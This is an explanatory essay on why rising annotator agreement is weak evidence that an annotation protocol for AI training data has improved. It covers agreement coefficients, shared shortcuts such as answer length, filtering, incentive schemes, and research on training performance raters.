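# Why annotator agreement can mislead as a test of a better annotation protocol

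## What annotator agreement measures and why teams rely on it

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called annotators, to label, rate or compare what those systems produce. The companies use these judgements to train new models and compare existing ones, so they need to check whether the judgements are good enough to use. They usually do this by measuring annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. Psychologists and content analysts have long used this measure, and computational linguists adopted it widely in the 1990s.

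In a typical task, an annotator reads a user's message and two chatbot answers, A and B, and says which answer is better. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the results of such a task on 720 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each pair. Each annotator could choose A, B or neither. The two annotators made the same choice on 59% of the pairs.

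The annotation protocol is everything that governs how labels are produced: the question, the instructions, the interface, the annotators' training and tools, the checks on their work, and the rule for combining several labels into one. A protocol change is a change to any of these. Teams commonly report agreement before and after the change and treat a rise as proof of better labels.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same annotators judge pairs of answers in two formats. In one, the annotators compared the two answers directly. In the other, on a separate occasion, they scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out the preference from the scores. Exact agreement was 59% for direct comparison and 54% for separate scoring. Using agreement as their measure of data quality, the researchers found no evidence that either format gave better data. But each annotator's two verdicts on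 the same pair matched only 60% of the time, so many labels changed even though agreement hardly did. The researchers concluded that the two formats may measure different things.

### Four ways to count agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more annotators, it is the average over all pairs. Some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose between A and B by coin toss will agree on about half the items, and two who pick at random among A, B and "neither" will agree on about a third. A team can therefore expect higher raw agreement just from removing the "neither" option.

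Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If Po is the raw agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

To get Pe, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, based on all annotators' labels pooled together. Alpha works with missing labels and any number of annotators, and it can count a one-point gap on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a four-point gap.

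Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet (2008) proposed it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* as a more stable alternative for data on which kappa gives odd results. For two labels, the chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average rate at which the annotators use one of them. It is largest when both labels are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one label becomes dominant.

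An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two annotators each judge 100 pairs of answers, then check 100 single answers for factual errors.

| | Which answer is better? (A / B) | Does it contain a factual error? (no / yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first label | 45 | 90 |
| Only annotator 1 gives the first label | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator 2 gives the first label | 5 | 5 |
| Both give the second label | 45 | 0 |
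| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

For the preference question, each annotator chose A half the time, so Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For the error question, each annotator answered "no" 95 times, so Pe = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which is slightly higher than the observed agreement of 0.90, and κ = (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

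### What a skewed set of items does to kappa

Statisticians often call this result a paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend it in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They argue that reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, even people who label without looking will agree most of the time. The test is therefore whether annotators agree on the rare category. In the invented example, each annotator flags five answers, with no overlap.

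Real data show the same pattern. *AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that trade shares, reports 94.43% raw agreement between two sets of annotations on 1,293 records, with a kappa of 0.483 and an AC1 of 0.938. All the disagreements are between "coherent" and "partially coherent". One annotator used "partially coherent" 15 times and the other 77 times, but both used it on only ten of the same records. Someone who saw only the raw agreement or the AC1 would not suspect that the annotators differed so much in their use of this label.

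Kappa depends on the items as well as on the annotators, which is a problem for before-and-after comparisons. Suppose two annotators check answers for factual errors. Each labels 95% of answers correctly, both among those with an error and among those without, and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of answers in any set, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the answers contain an error, 0.45 if 5% do, and 0.14 if 1% do. If a team tests old instructions on a batch with few errors and new instructions on a batch with many, kappa will rise even if the new instructions don't make the annotators more accurate.

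Batches sometimes change along with protocols. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of medical trial abstracts in which annotators marked the outcomes studied, reports an average kappa of 0.748 for the first version of its guidelines and 0.738 for the second. The annotators applied the first version to 360 abstracts from one collection and the second to 140 from another. Because the abstracts changed along with the guidelines, we cannot tell from the two figures whether the revision helped, hurt or did nothing.

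Discarding data can also raise the agreement coefficient. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA collected ratings of chatbot answers. For helpfulness, a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after a round of improvements and 0.791 after a final filter. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, and reviewers checked every annotation at least twice, which could well have made the ratings better. Other steps raised agreement simply by removing disagreement. The team collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three closest to one another. The labelling company removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. The final filter dropped about 10% of the samples because their ratings were too far apart. In all, the final dataset left out about half of the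 annotations.

Filtering can raise agreement without any new judgments. When Dsouza and Kovatchev set aside the pairs with the widest disagreement, about 13% of the total, kappa for the preference question rose from 0.40 to 0.64. Filtering of this kind may still remove careless work, but it can also remove the work of an annotator who spots an error that the others miss, because both result in low agreement.

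### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of only one kind of reliability. Another kind is whether the same annotator labels the same items the same way some weeks later, which few teams check.

Agreement alone does not establish validity, because annotators can share a bias. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and so give the same wrong account. In a preference task, annotators might all assume that the longer answer is more helpful. They would agree with one another, and would agree again if they repeated the task a month later.

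Accuracy is how often labels match the property they are supposed to record. To check it, a team needs a reference from outside the group of annotators. One option is a gold set, a collection of items with trusted labels, usually from experts who have settled their disagreements. Another is to use seeded errors, which are flaws the team plants on purpose so that it knows the right answers in advance. A majority vote among the annotators is not an outside reference, because it includes any mistakes that most of them make.

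A less direct check uses a reward model, which is trained on human preference labels to score AI answers. Its accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Held-out accuracy is measured on labels kept back from the same annotation project, which can contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Wang and colleagues tested on RewardBench, a separate public set of 2,985 comparisons. A model trained on their data scored 88.8%, and the same base model trained on the predecessor dataset scored 66.1%. That is good evidence for the new dataset as a whole but weaker evidence for the new protocol, since the prompts and answers had changed too.

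### The case for agreement

There are good arguments for using agreement, and the most practical is that it requires no ground truth, only a second annotator's labels for some of the items. A team that already had the right label for every item would not need annotators, and gold labels from experts are slow and expensive to make.

Measuring agreement also exposes unclear instructions. During the first trial for *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of news about conflict in the Horn of Africa, annotators agreed poorly on which events were relevant. The team clarified ambiguous cases, added examples and held feedback sessions, and average kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.63. The first instructions evidently had a problem, and low agreement helped to find it. The 0.63 deserves more caution than the 0.31 because it rests on 20 examples and averages the scores of four annotators, and the team removed a fifth annotator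 from the final annotation for low agreement with the others.

Agreement also limits how accurate annotators can be on average, if every item has exactly one right label. Whenever two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share d of the items, their average accuracy can be at most 1 − d/2. The 59% agreement in Dsouza and Kovatchev's task would put average accuracy at no more than 79.5%, if each pair had a right answer. This is what Artstein and Poesio mean when they call reliability a prerequisite for validity.

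The formula sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. Even with perfect agreement, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A protocol change that raises agreement therefore raises the highest possible accuracy, but it may not raise actual accuracy. The limit also applies to individual annotators, not to their combined verdict. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, any two of them agree on only 68% of two-label items, but the majority vote of all three is right about 90% of the time.

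How much of this applies to preferences is debatable. Two people may want different things from a chatbot without either being wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for such judgements. I would still use it for them, but low agreement could reflect varied tastes as easily as poor work.

### What teams do and what current guidance tells them

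Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them as managers. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement between annotators, and four had compared labels with a gold set. Most of the managers tried to reach high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their labels as valid, though they acknowledged that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct. One interviewee described a gap between what peer reviewers accept and what researchers ought to do.

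Another interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and enlarged the stretch of text that counted as one item because this would increase agreement. A claim about a woman that came up three times in an exchange then counted only once. The interviewee pointed out that repetition matters to the people listening. Only ten people were interviewed, all in research roles in North America, so the interviews cannot show how common such trade-offs are, especially in commercial labelling firms.

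Guidance published in 2026 conflicts on whether to use fixed thresholds for kappa. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) tells teams to rely on agreement when judging whether revised instructions have worked, and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rejects raw agreement as inadequate but treats a kappa of 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) reviews the coefficients and finds that no such thresholds are universally accepted. Artstein and Poesio had already called the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". James's position is more convincing because kappa varies so much with the mix of items.

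James recommends choosing a coefficient to suit the type of label and the number of annotators, and reporting a confidence interval with it. The interval is important, though reports usually omit it. For the preference question in the invented example, with 100 items and a kappa of 0.80, the standard error is roughly √(0.90 × 0.10/100)/0.50 = 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 between two separate samples of that size could easily be noise.

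On skewed data, it makes sense to report more than one coefficient. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating AI question-answering systems, reports both kappa and AC1. But a team should not switch between them. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the familiar verbal scale for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") does not suit AC1. Coefficients can differ widely even on the same ratings. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.157 and an average AC2 (the version of AC1 for rating scales) of 0.764 for one set of ratings.

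None of these coefficients can detect a mistake that the annotators share. James therefore asks teams to report evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an external reference, alongside agreement, and warns that biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Tight deadlines can also produce it by pushing annotators towards quick, superficial judgements.

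## How a shared shortcut raises agreement and lowers accuracy

When annotators hurry, they may go by a surface cue, such as an answer's length or confident tone, instead of checking the content. If they all use the same cue, they will agree whether or not it points to the right answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give an example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. Most people asked which US state is closest to Africa will guess Florida, but the answer is Maine.

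Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, three of whom blamed some annotation errors on shortcuts of this kind, such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how 300 crowdworkers read while choosing between two chatbot answers. The interface blurred the text, and annotators moved the mouse over words to reveal them. They often chose without reading to the end, and skipped more of the answer they rejected. Two annotators who stop early will both miss an error in the last lines, and may well agree.

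Annotators who agreed with each other read slightly faster than those who disagreed (315 against 338 milliseconds per word) and looked at about the same share of the words. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. But they had no measure of accuracy, so they could not have detected errors that both annotators made by skimming. Their results also don't show that faster reading causes agreement. Easy pairs might lead to both faster reading and agreement, and annotators who agreed re-read more often.

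### A model of annotators who share a cue

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers, A and B, and one answer in each pair is better. The better answer is A half the time, and so is the answer the cue favours. On a share s of the pairs, every annotator picks the answer the cue favours, which is right with probability q. On the remaining pairs, each annotator judges the content and is right with probability p, independently of the others.

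On the cue pairs, annotators always agree. On the others, two annotators agree if both are right, which has probability p², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement: A = s + (1 − s)(p² + (1 − p)²)

accuracy = sq + (1 − s)p.

Each annotator picks each of the two options half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (A − 0.5)/0.5 = 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement. The table uses q = 0.6, which makes the cue only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

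| | s | p | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cue | 0 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 84.4% |
| Cue on half the pairs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 81.25% | 0.625 | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| Cue on most pairs | 0.8 | 0.75 | 92.5% | 0.85 | 63% | 64.9% |
| Cue on few pairs | 0.2 | 0.75 | 70% | 0.40 | 72% | 79.5% |
| No shared cue, better judgement | 0 | 0.85 | 74.5% | 0.49 | 85% | 93.9% |

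The annotators on a hypothetical team judge every pair on its content. The team then sets a tighter deadline, and the annotators start using the cue on half the pairs. Agreement rises from 62.5% to 81.25% and kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.625, but accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. Anyone who looked only at agreement or kappa would call the change a clear success.

A better interface can also lower agreement. If annotators use the cue on 80% of pairs, and a new interface gets them to check the content so that they use it on only 20%, accuracy rises from 63% to 72%. But agreement drops from 92.5% to 70%, so a team that judges interfaces by agreement would reject the better one.

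Agreement is a good guide to accuracy when nobody uses the cue and training improves the annotators' own judgement. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.85 increases agreement from 62.5% to 74.5% and accuracy from 75% to 85%. Many people probably have this case in mind when they treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Agreement does not depend on q, so it would be the same whether the cue were always right or always wrong. As s rises, agreement always rises, at a rate of 2p(1 − p), while accuracy changes at a rate of q − p. Accuracy therefore falls if the cue is less reliable than the annotators' own judgement and rises if it is more reliable.

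Kappa can't separate these cases either, since it corrects only for chance agreement. If annotators made their mistakes independently, their accuracy would be (1 + √κ)/2, or 96% for a kappa of 0.85. The annotators who use the cue on 80% of pairs have that kappa, but their accuracy is 63%.

The same problem arises at low levels of agreement. De Langis and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for their 1,000 pairs, which matches the kappa in the table's first row. If those pairs had right answers, this figure would fit annotators who were independently right 75% of the time. It would fit equally well if they followed a cue with q = 0.6 on 20% of pairs and were right 62.5% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of only 62%.

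### Why a majority vote does not fix it

A majority vote corrects many independent mistakes. With no shared cue, a majority of three raises accuracy from 75% to 84.4%. When annotators use the cue on 80% of pairs, the vote raises accuracy only from 63% to 64.9%.

With more annotators, the majority vote would eventually be right on nearly all the content pairs. But the annotators would all cast the same vote on each cue pair, so the majority would still be wrong on a share s(1 − q) of all pairs, which is 32% when s = 0.8.

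A cue can even make each annotator more accurate but the group less accurate. Kong and Schoenebeck describe a class of students grading essays, half of which are good. A careful grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time. A grader who looks only at writing style judges the style correctly 90% of the time, and style matches quality in 80% of essays. Grading by style therefore gives the right answer on quality 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 70% for careful grading. Two style graders also agree more often, on 82% of essays against 58%. But if ten graders vote and a coin toss settles ties, the careful group is right about 90% of the time and the style group only 80%. A team that plans to combine labels should therefore test the accuracy of the combined labels as well as that of single annotators.

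### What agreement does guarantee

Low agreement caps the accuracy that annotators can reach on average. With only two possible labels, agreement also sets a lower limit, and a short proof gives both. Suppose each item has one right answer. Two annotators agree on a share A of the items. Let r be the share of all items on which both are right, which must lie between 0 and A. On the remaining 1 − A they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Their mean accuracy is therefore

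r + (1 − A)/2.

Setting r to 0 and then to A shows that mean accuracy lies between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. With more than two labels, the upper limit still holds, but the lower limit drops to zero because two annotators who disagree can both be wrong.

The agreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their mean accuracy. They can't reach a mean accuracy of 90%, for instance, unless they agree on at least 80% of items. So low agreement can prove, without any gold set, that individual labels are not accurate enough.

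Low agreement also reveals random carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies how to monitor people who label preference data, assumes that unmonitored annotators will start labelling at random to save effort. Random labels lower agreement towards chance, so a team would soon notice. Annotators who all take the same shortcut are much harder to notice.

High agreement narrows down accuracy less than low agreement does. The gap between the lowest and highest possible mean accuracy equals the agreement rate, A, so it widens as agreement rises. At 62.5% agreement, mean accuracy could be anywhere from 18.75% to 81.25%, and at 92.5%, anywhere from 3.75% to 96.25%. Accuracy near the bottom of these ranges is unlikely in practice, since the annotators would have to be wrong on nearly everything they agree about. But ruling it out takes outside knowledge of how often agreed labels are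 right.

If c is the share of agreed labels that are right, then r = cA, and mean accuracy becomes 1/2 + A(c − 1/2). A team that measures agreement learns A but not c. In the model, c is 90% with no shared cue, 71.5% when annotators use the cue on half the pairs, and 64% when they use it on four-fifths of them. To estimate c, a team has to check some of the agreed items against an outside reference. Many teams send only the disputed items to an expert, so they can't estimate c.

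### Other ways to raise agreement without better judgement

Discussion is the hardest case to assess, because it can improve labels as well as make them more alike. If two annotators talk until they settle on a joint answer, they will agree 100% of the time, so agreement within the pair is meaningless. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models that score AI edits of images. For each sample, two experts discussed five edited images and ranked them together. To test this protocol, the team had four experts rank a set of samples alone, and had eight other experts, in four pairs, rank the same samples after discussion. They avoided measuring agreement within pairs by comparing single experts with one another and pairs with other pairs.

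By the team's strictest measure, the rate of identical rankings was higher for pairs of experts than for single experts: 95.00% versus 82.88% on whether an edit left the rest of the image intact, 90.32% versus 79.06% on overall quality, and 93.33% versus 90.29% on following the instruction.

Luo and colleagues think the pairs did better because two people catch small distortions that one overlooks, which is plausible. Suppose each expert notices a given flaw 90% of the time. Two experts who work alone will then agree about it 82% of the time. If a pair notices whatever either member notices, it will catch the flaw 99% of the time, and two such pairs will agree 98% of the time. But discussion could also explain the result in another way. The most visible flaw may be the easiest to argue for, so each pair might rank by it and pay less attention to the rest.

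The team's check on correctness can't show which explanation is right, because they compared each ranking with a majority vote of all the available annotations, not with an outside reference. For changes to the rest of the image, pairs matched the vote 99.55% of the time and single experts 96.41%. A stronger test would distort some backgrounds on purpose and count how many distortions the experts notice. It would also be fairer to compare each pair with the combined rankings of two experts who work alone, since a pair uses twice as many people as a single expert.

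Showing every annotator the same machine suggestion can also raise agreement, because people's judgments tend to shift towards a suggestion they see first.

Larger units of text, like those in the trial-transcript project that Harvey and colleagues describe, raise agreement by making the question easier. Suppose an exchange contains three stereotyped remarks, and each annotator spots each one with probability 0.8. Two annotators will agree about any one remark 68% of the time. If they only have to say whether the exchange contains any such remark, each will be right 99.2% of the time, and they will agree 98% of the time. The new labels are accurate for the easier question, but they no longer record how many remarks the exchange contains.

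Coarser categories can raise agreement in a similar way. Merging "coherent" with "partially coherent" in the AStockArena records would raise raw agreement from 94.43% to 100% without anyone rechecking a record. Merging them is reasonable if nobody needs the distinction. Otherwise, it hides that the annotators could not draw the distinction consistently.

Dropping disputed items is more defensible, since it can remove real mistakes, but its effect depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make. Suppose two annotators label every pair and the team discards those on which they disagree, so that agreement on the remaining pairs is 100%. With no shared cue and p = 0.75, the team keeps 62.5% of the pairs, and accuracy on these is 90%, up from 75%. If the annotators use the cue on half the pairs, the team keeps 81.25%, and accuracy rises only from 67.5% to 71.5%. Cue pairs also grow from 50% to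 62% of the data, because annotators never disagree on them, so a reward model trained on the remaining labels is more likely to learn the cue.

Removing annotators who disagree with the rest can do more harm. In a batch where all but one annotator follow the cue, the cue-followers might always agree with one another and be right 60% of the time, while the one who judges the content is right 75% of the time. The careful annotator would match the others on only 55% of pairs (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), so a filter based on agreement would remove the most accurate person on the team.

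### Paying annotators to agree

Annotators who know they can lose work for disagreeing have a reason to guess what others will say. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others (2025) in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of people. They point out that disagreement on that scale more likely comes from unclear instructions, or from items that do not contain enough information to judge.

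Some researchers have proposed paying people for agreement. Peer prediction pays each person based on how their reports compare with other people's, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The simplest version pays for every match. These researchers hope that careful, honest reports will resemble one another, so that each person earns the most by being careful and honest if the others are.

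*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows what goes wrong when people also have access to superficial signals. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. Length, formatting and grammatical errors take almost no effort to notice, and students can coordinate on them without speaking to one another.

In the earlier model, annotators can be strongly tempted to follow the cue. Suppose a team pays $1 per match. If everyone judges the content, each person earns 62.5 cents per pair on average, minus the value of their effort. If everyone follows the cue, each earns $1. A careful annotator among cue followers earns 55 cents, so they have good reason to follow the cue too. A single cue follower among careful annotators also earns 55 cents, 7.5 cents less than careful work pays. So if the effort of careful work is worth more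 than 7.5 cents per pair, even a group that starts out careful will not stay careful.

More sophisticated payment rules subtract the agreement expected from people's answers on other items, much as kappa does. This removes the reward for always answering "A", but not the reward for following a cue that varies from item to item. After the rule subtracts 50 cents for chance agreement, annotators who all follow the cue still earn 50 cents per pair, while careful annotators earn 12.5 cents, before accounting for their effort.

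Gao and colleagues prove a general version for payment rules that use only people's reports and require no advance knowledge of how their signals are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which everyone would be better off reporting a low-effort signal than judging carefully. When careful judgements and low-effort signals follow the same statistical pattern, the rule must pay the same for both, even though careful judgement takes more work.

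Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. In the model, suppose a correct answer on a checked pair earns $1 and careful judgement costs 5 cents per pair. Careful work earns 15 cents more than following the cue on each checked pair, so it pays off once the team checks more than a third of the pairs. If the team also paid for matches on unchecked pairs, a careful annotator whose peers all followed the cue would earn 45 cents less than they did on each of those pairs. The team would then have to check about five pairs in six before careful work paid off. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed.

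*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes how widely this result applies, because Gao and colleagues fix the payments in advance and add them up item by item. A team could instead pay more for each checked item and check fewer, or rank annotators by score and pay them by rank. In one of the paper's simulations with payment by rank, simply rewarding matches between annotators motivated effort better than checking 60% of tasks against the truth. But the simulated annotators who made no effort answered at random, so they had no shared cue to follow. Xu and colleagues accept that shared cues that take little effort to notice could still be a very strong objection to peer prediction. Their example is people who label chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound. Experiments suggest that assertive wording does make annotators less likely to notice factual errors.

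Kong and Schoenebeck try to design payments that graders can't exploit by reporting low-effort signals. They ask people for their own judgement and for the answer they would expect from someone less careful. A good grader can say that an essay is weak and predict that a hasty reader will like it, so the payment rule can reward what the grader knows beyond the low-effort signal. This works only if better-informed people know what less-informed people believe, and the team must either know which signals take little effort or collect enough tasks to work it out.

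Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to written reviews in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. They use a language model to estimate how much one review of a paper helps to predict another, beyond what the paper's abstract reveals. On reviews from a machine learning conference, human reviews scored highest, followed by those from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Accounting for the abstract increased the penalty for machine-written reviews. The method can remove only the shortcuts that a team thinks to include, so accounting for the abstract won't remove the effect of a confident tone that reviews share. Lu and colleagues partly address this by first having a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style.

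Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a scheme for paying people to make comparisons, including those used to train chatbots. Annotators earn more if they all report honestly than if they all follow any other strategy. This guarantee assumes that people's comparisons fit a consistent ranking of the items. Length also produces a consistent ranking, so the scheme seems unable to distinguish comparisons of length from comparisons of quality.

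Checks against known answers avoid this problem, but a team has to choose them well. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes them for preference data but notes that such data often lack true labels. Where true labels exist, it helps to pick items on which the cue points to the wrong answer. In the model, an annotator earns 75 cents more on each of these items by working carefully than by following the cue, so checking about 7% of all pairs would be enough. The team would also need to mix in other checks, or annotators might learn to pick the opposite of the answer the cue suggests.

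## Training people to rate job performance and essays

Managers who score employees and teachers who grade essays are annotators too, and psychologists were testing ways to train them long before anyone collected judgements of chatbot answers. At first they judged the training by whether it removed suspicious patterns from the ratings. When some of them also measured accuracy, they found that training could reduce these patterns without making the ratings more accurate, and in one experiment the ratings became less accurate.

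### Training people out of rating errors

Researchers worried most about leniency, the tendency to give everyone favourable scores, and halo, the tendency to let one impression influence every score. With halo, an employee who charms customers also gets high marks for planning. Researchers usually looked for leniency in the average score, and for halo in how similar an employee's scores on different qualities were. But Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles for *Rating the Ratings* and found that definitions varied.

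Rater-error training teaches people to recognise and avoid patterns such as halo and leniency. Its designers assumed that ratings that showed these patterns less would be more accurate.

Neither pattern is a measure of agreement. If two managers each lower every score by one point, their ratings look less lenient, but they agree as often as before. Studies of error training therefore can't show directly what happens when agreement rises, but they do test the similar inference that a better-looking statistic means better ratings.

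The best-known training programme was a workshop that Latham, Wexley and Pursell described in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975). They randomly assigned 60 managers in a large corporation to the workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, managers watched job candidates on videotape and rated them, then compared ratings and discussed their errors.

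Six months later, all the managers rated new candidates. Each test came in two versions, which differed in something that should not have affected the rating. In one test, an average applicant appeared after either a strong applicant or a weak one. On a nine-point scale, untrained managers gave the average applicant 3.0 after the strong one and 6.5 after the weak one. Managers from the workshop gave 5.8 and 5.9.

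This is better evidence than a change in the average score, because both versions featured the same applicant. It suggests the workshop removed the influence of the previous candidate. But Latham and colleagues did not compare the ratings with a reference score, so managers could have passed by giving the applicant the same wrong score both times.

### True scores and what they revealed

To measure accuracy, researchers needed performances for which they already had trusted scores. The psychologist Walter Borman had actors perform scripted scenes, such as a manager talking to a problem subordinate, written to show different levels of skill. Experts studied the scripts and the rating scales before they rated the recordings. Researchers called the experts' ratings "true scores" and measured how close other people's ratings came to them.

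Studies measured closeness in several ways, which can give different results. Some correlated each person's ratings with the true scores, and others took the average distance between the two. Someone who scores every manager two points too low has a perfect correlation but an average error of two points.

In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman adapted the workshop for 123 students. The training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. In 1975, he had found that a short lecture to managers also reduced halo but had no clear effect on the validity of their ratings.

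Bernardin and Pence reported a worse outcome in *Effects of Rater Training* (1980). According to Stamoulis's *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (1990), some undergraduates in their experiment received error training, others attended a 45-minute session on what good and bad performance looked like, and a control group received no training. Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy as the average distance between each student's ratings and target scores from a separate group of people. Students with error training gave lower, more widely spread scores, as the training encouraged, but they rated less accurately than untrained students.

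Bernardin and Pence concluded that the students had learned a new response set, a habit of giving scores in a certain pattern. Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 for three skills. An untrained manager who gives 6, 6 and 6 is off by a third of a point on average. After a warning about leniency and halo, the manager gives 6, 4 and 5. These scores are lower and more varied, but the average error has doubled to two-thirds of a point.

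The patterns that researchers called errors may also be partly real. Someone who is good at one part of a job is often good at others, so an accurate set of scores will show some halo. Companies try to hire good workers and may dismiss bad ones, so high scores may be deserved. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) cites a summary of four studies in which ratings with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate. Halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, or a correlation of about 0.28.

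Pulakos then ran her own experiment, assigning 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training taught them what each quality on the rating form meant and which behaviours to look for. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, while accuracy training made the ratings more accurate. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

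The evidence that error training fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Borman and Pulakos found no loss of accuracy from error training alone. Even so, anyone who judged these programmes by the amount of halo in the ratings would have called them successful.

### Teaching a common standard

Frame-of-reference training is meant to give all raters the same idea of good, average and poor performance. The trainer defines each quality on the rating form and describes behaviour at different levels. Raters then practise on sample performances, and the trainer tells them the correct scores and explains the reasons.

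By 1990, Stamoulis could cite six published studies of frame-of-reference training or something close to it. All had some evidence that it improved accuracy, but the evidence was uneven. In Bernardin and Pence's experiment, a session without practice or feedback led to more accurate ratings than error training did, but not more accurate than no training. In a study by Hedge and Kavanagh, frame-of-reference training slightly improved accuracy but also increased halo, so the ratings would have looked worse by the older standard.

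Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), 144 students watched videotaped managers. Half rated how effective each manager was, and the other half counted how often the manager showed certain behaviours. Within each half, some students learned to evaluate behaviour against a common standard, some learned to notice and count behaviours, and a control group did an unrelated role-play exercise. Agreement in the table is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives the same scores.

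| Task | Training | Average distance from true scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate effectiveness | Evaluating | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rate effectiveness | Counting | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Rate effectiveness | None | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Count behaviours | Evaluating | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Count behaviours | Counting | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Count behaviours | None | 0.41 | 0.62 |

For both tasks, the training designed for the task produced the most accurate ratings and the highest agreement, so someone who saw only the agreement figures would have picked the right training. Training in evaluation barely changed accuracy or agreement for students who had to count.

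But agreement was a much weaker signal. For students who rated effectiveness, the gap in accuracy between the best training and none was about two standard deviations. With just 24 students in each group, only one difference in agreement across the five qualities was statistically significant. On one quality, how well managers built rapport, agreement was 0.69 with the matching training and 0.52 without training, though accuracy did not differ. That difference could be noise, but it shows why a team should check accuracy for each kind of judgement as well as overall.

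Two reviews found that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training by their effects on halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings and the accuracy of observation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies. The 1994 review did not include agreement among its four outcomes, so its results can't show how often agreement and accuracy change together.

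The training also does not work in every setting. Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' stitching and knot-tying. *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* reports no significant effect.

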